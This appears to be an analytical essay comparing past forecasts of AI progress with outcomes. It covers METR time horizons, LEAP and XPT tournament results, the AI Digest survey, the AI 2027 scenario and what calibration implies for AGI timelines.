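In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that it completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

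METR's latest results, from November, include 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). LEAP asked about the 80% horizon, which is much shorter. In early spring the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, while one leading model had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Todd wrote in October that his own LEAP forecast, an 80% horizon of 6 hours by the end of the year, seemed on track. LEAP's medians are therefore very likely too low, perhaps by a factor of nearly two.

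The panel's longer-range forecasts imply slower growth than even its own forecast for December. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, but the panel's median date for eight hours was 2030. Either the experts expected growth to slow sharply, or they didn't compare their two answers.

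Forecasters can also declare a forecast wrong too soon. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. Yet November's figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast's median, although METR had changed the tasks by then. The March measurement was also very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. From May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had.

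### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's score on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The actual score fell in the far upper tail of their probability distributions.

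Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, at the 66th. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the Metaculus crowd was also well calibrated in these contests. Machine-learning researchers improved by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

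The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows the same difference between superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the questions that had resolved by 2025 and gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
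| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to general optimism about technology.

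Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

### The mathematics forecast

AI researchers made the largest error. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. That was 21 months after the survey, compared with the 29 years the researchers had forecast.

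A median forecast isn't wrong just because the event came early, since half the probability lies before the median. Whether it was wrong depends on how much probability the researchers gave to the first 21 months. If they thought the chance of a solution was the same every year, a median 29 years away implies only about a 4% chance that soon. If they expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved, that figure would be even lower.

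Later forecasts were less far off. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts a similar question in August and September 2025, and counted substantial help from AI as well as a full solution. The experts gave such a result a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to Victoria Bazir. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

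Researchers have a better record on easier tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey against what AI could do in 2023, and judged that the experts had neither underestimated nor exaggerated progress. Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than respondents in 2016 for most of the tasks that appeared in both surveys.

### Forecasters who came closer

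*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, in the winter of 2024–25. As a group, they expected human-level AI early. Epoch AI compared their answers with what happened. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
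|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
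| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The weapons result is debatable because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected that question to go unresolved. A fourth question, on persuasion, did go unresolved.

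The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, partly by luck. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median of those made after it was about 10 points too high. These errors happened to offset each other when the two groups were combined.

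The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the respondents were unusually optimistic. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was actually $6.4 billion at the start of the year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

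The AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90% in August.

The overall figure averages very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon ran at 66% of the speed of the curve originally published, which contained an error, but at 104% of the speed of a central trajectory from the model behind that curve. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, would have raised the February mean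 from about 65% to 75%.

The scenario moves from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the whole of 2027. If events proceeded at a constant 70–90% of the scenario's pace from its publication in April 2025, this period would start between March and October 2027 and end between spring 2028 and early 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power to delay events further, before accounting for any speedup from AI contributing to its own development.

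By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario, relying mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't check that estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

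### Checking the stated intervals

A forecaster who gives 80% intervals is well calibrated if about 80% of them contain the outcome. If fewer do, the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place. Misses on both sides suggest overconfidence, while misses nearly all on one side suggest that the forecaster consistently underestimates or overestimates the pace of progress. When forecasts give full distributions, as Steinhardt's did, one can also check the percentile at which each outcome fell. Over many questions, a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution.

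On average, about 77% of the intervals in the AI Digest survey contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. This is limited evidence of good calibration because the more than one hundred people who answered each question were all predicting the same seven outcomes. If revenue had only tripled, many of the intervals that missed would have contained it.

Overconfidence is sometimes visible before a question resolves. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on questions about AI in 2027. On a question about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and far apart that no outcome could fall inside more than half of them.

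Five questions can show very little about how well calibrated one forecaster is. Three of Todd's scored forecasts fell inside his intervals and two fell outside. If these were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still miss at least two of the five 26% of the time.

Related questions provide even less information, because a single surprise can decide them all. The XPT's four AI outcomes all depended on how quickly language models improved. The experts gave each outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI, but this assumes the outcomes were independent. If one underlying fact decided all four, the odds are closer to 3 to 1. That is some reason to prefer the experts on AI progress, but not enough to show whose AGI date is better.

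### From benchmarks to AGI dates

If a group expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, its AGI dates may also be too late. The AI Futures Project used this reasoning in April 2026, when it moved its dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. The argument is strongest for the 10% date, which mostly reflects scenarios where current methods keep working, and weaker for the later dates, which depend more on scenarios where those methods stall.

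Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the skills measured by benchmarks will lead directly to AGI, in which case it would arrive between 2030 and 2050. Otherwise, AGI needs something more and would arrive between 2040 and 2120. Within each period, every date is equally likely. The forecaster then learns that benchmark scores are rising twice as fast as expected. This halves the wait in the first case, so AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2038.

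| | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2035 | 2053 | 2106 |
| Faster progress, chance of the direct route still 40% | 2030 | 2053 | 2106 |
| Faster progress, chance of the direct route raised to 60% | 2029 | 2036 | 2100 |

News of fast progress moves a forecaster's 10% date about five years earlier, even if they remain just as doubtful about benchmarks. Their median moves only if the progress also convinces them that benchmarks measure most of what AGI needs, which people disagree about.

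In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Companies can train AI on a task by rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether the work is good. Kapoor and his colleagues had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

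Other tests from November 2026 had similar results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so poor performance today doesn't show that progress on those tasks has stopped.

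The delay this implies depends on whether the gap is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of AI time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. If a 33-fold gap stayed constant while both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmark by only about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and fast benchmark progress will be a poor guide to the median AGI date. Critics have replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

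The mathematics forecast can support either side. It was far too late, and many people thought the task required original ideas. But a computer can check a proof, so mathematics suits current training methods unusually well. Researchers had also expected AI to solve a famous problem in 2054, later than the 2047 median that the 2023 survey gave for HLMI, when machines could do every task. A milestone they expected to be among the last came early. This is better evidence that they misjudged which tasks are hard for AI than that every other task will soon follow.

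In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the five benchmarks. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some people expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still give late AGI dates because they doubt that the gains mean much, so high scores can't show that those dates are wrong. Similarly, XPT participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

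Anyone who moves a group's AGI dates earlier because it underestimated past progress should first check whether the group has already made that correction. Superforecasters gave much later dates than AI experts in the 2022 tournament, but slightly earlier ones than LEAP's experts in spring 2026. Moving the superforecasters' 2047 median earlier because of their 2022 errors could therefore correct for the same errors twice. Their forecast for the 80% time horizon is a better reason for an adjustment, because they made it in the same survey as the AGI forecast and it was nearly out of date before the survey closed.
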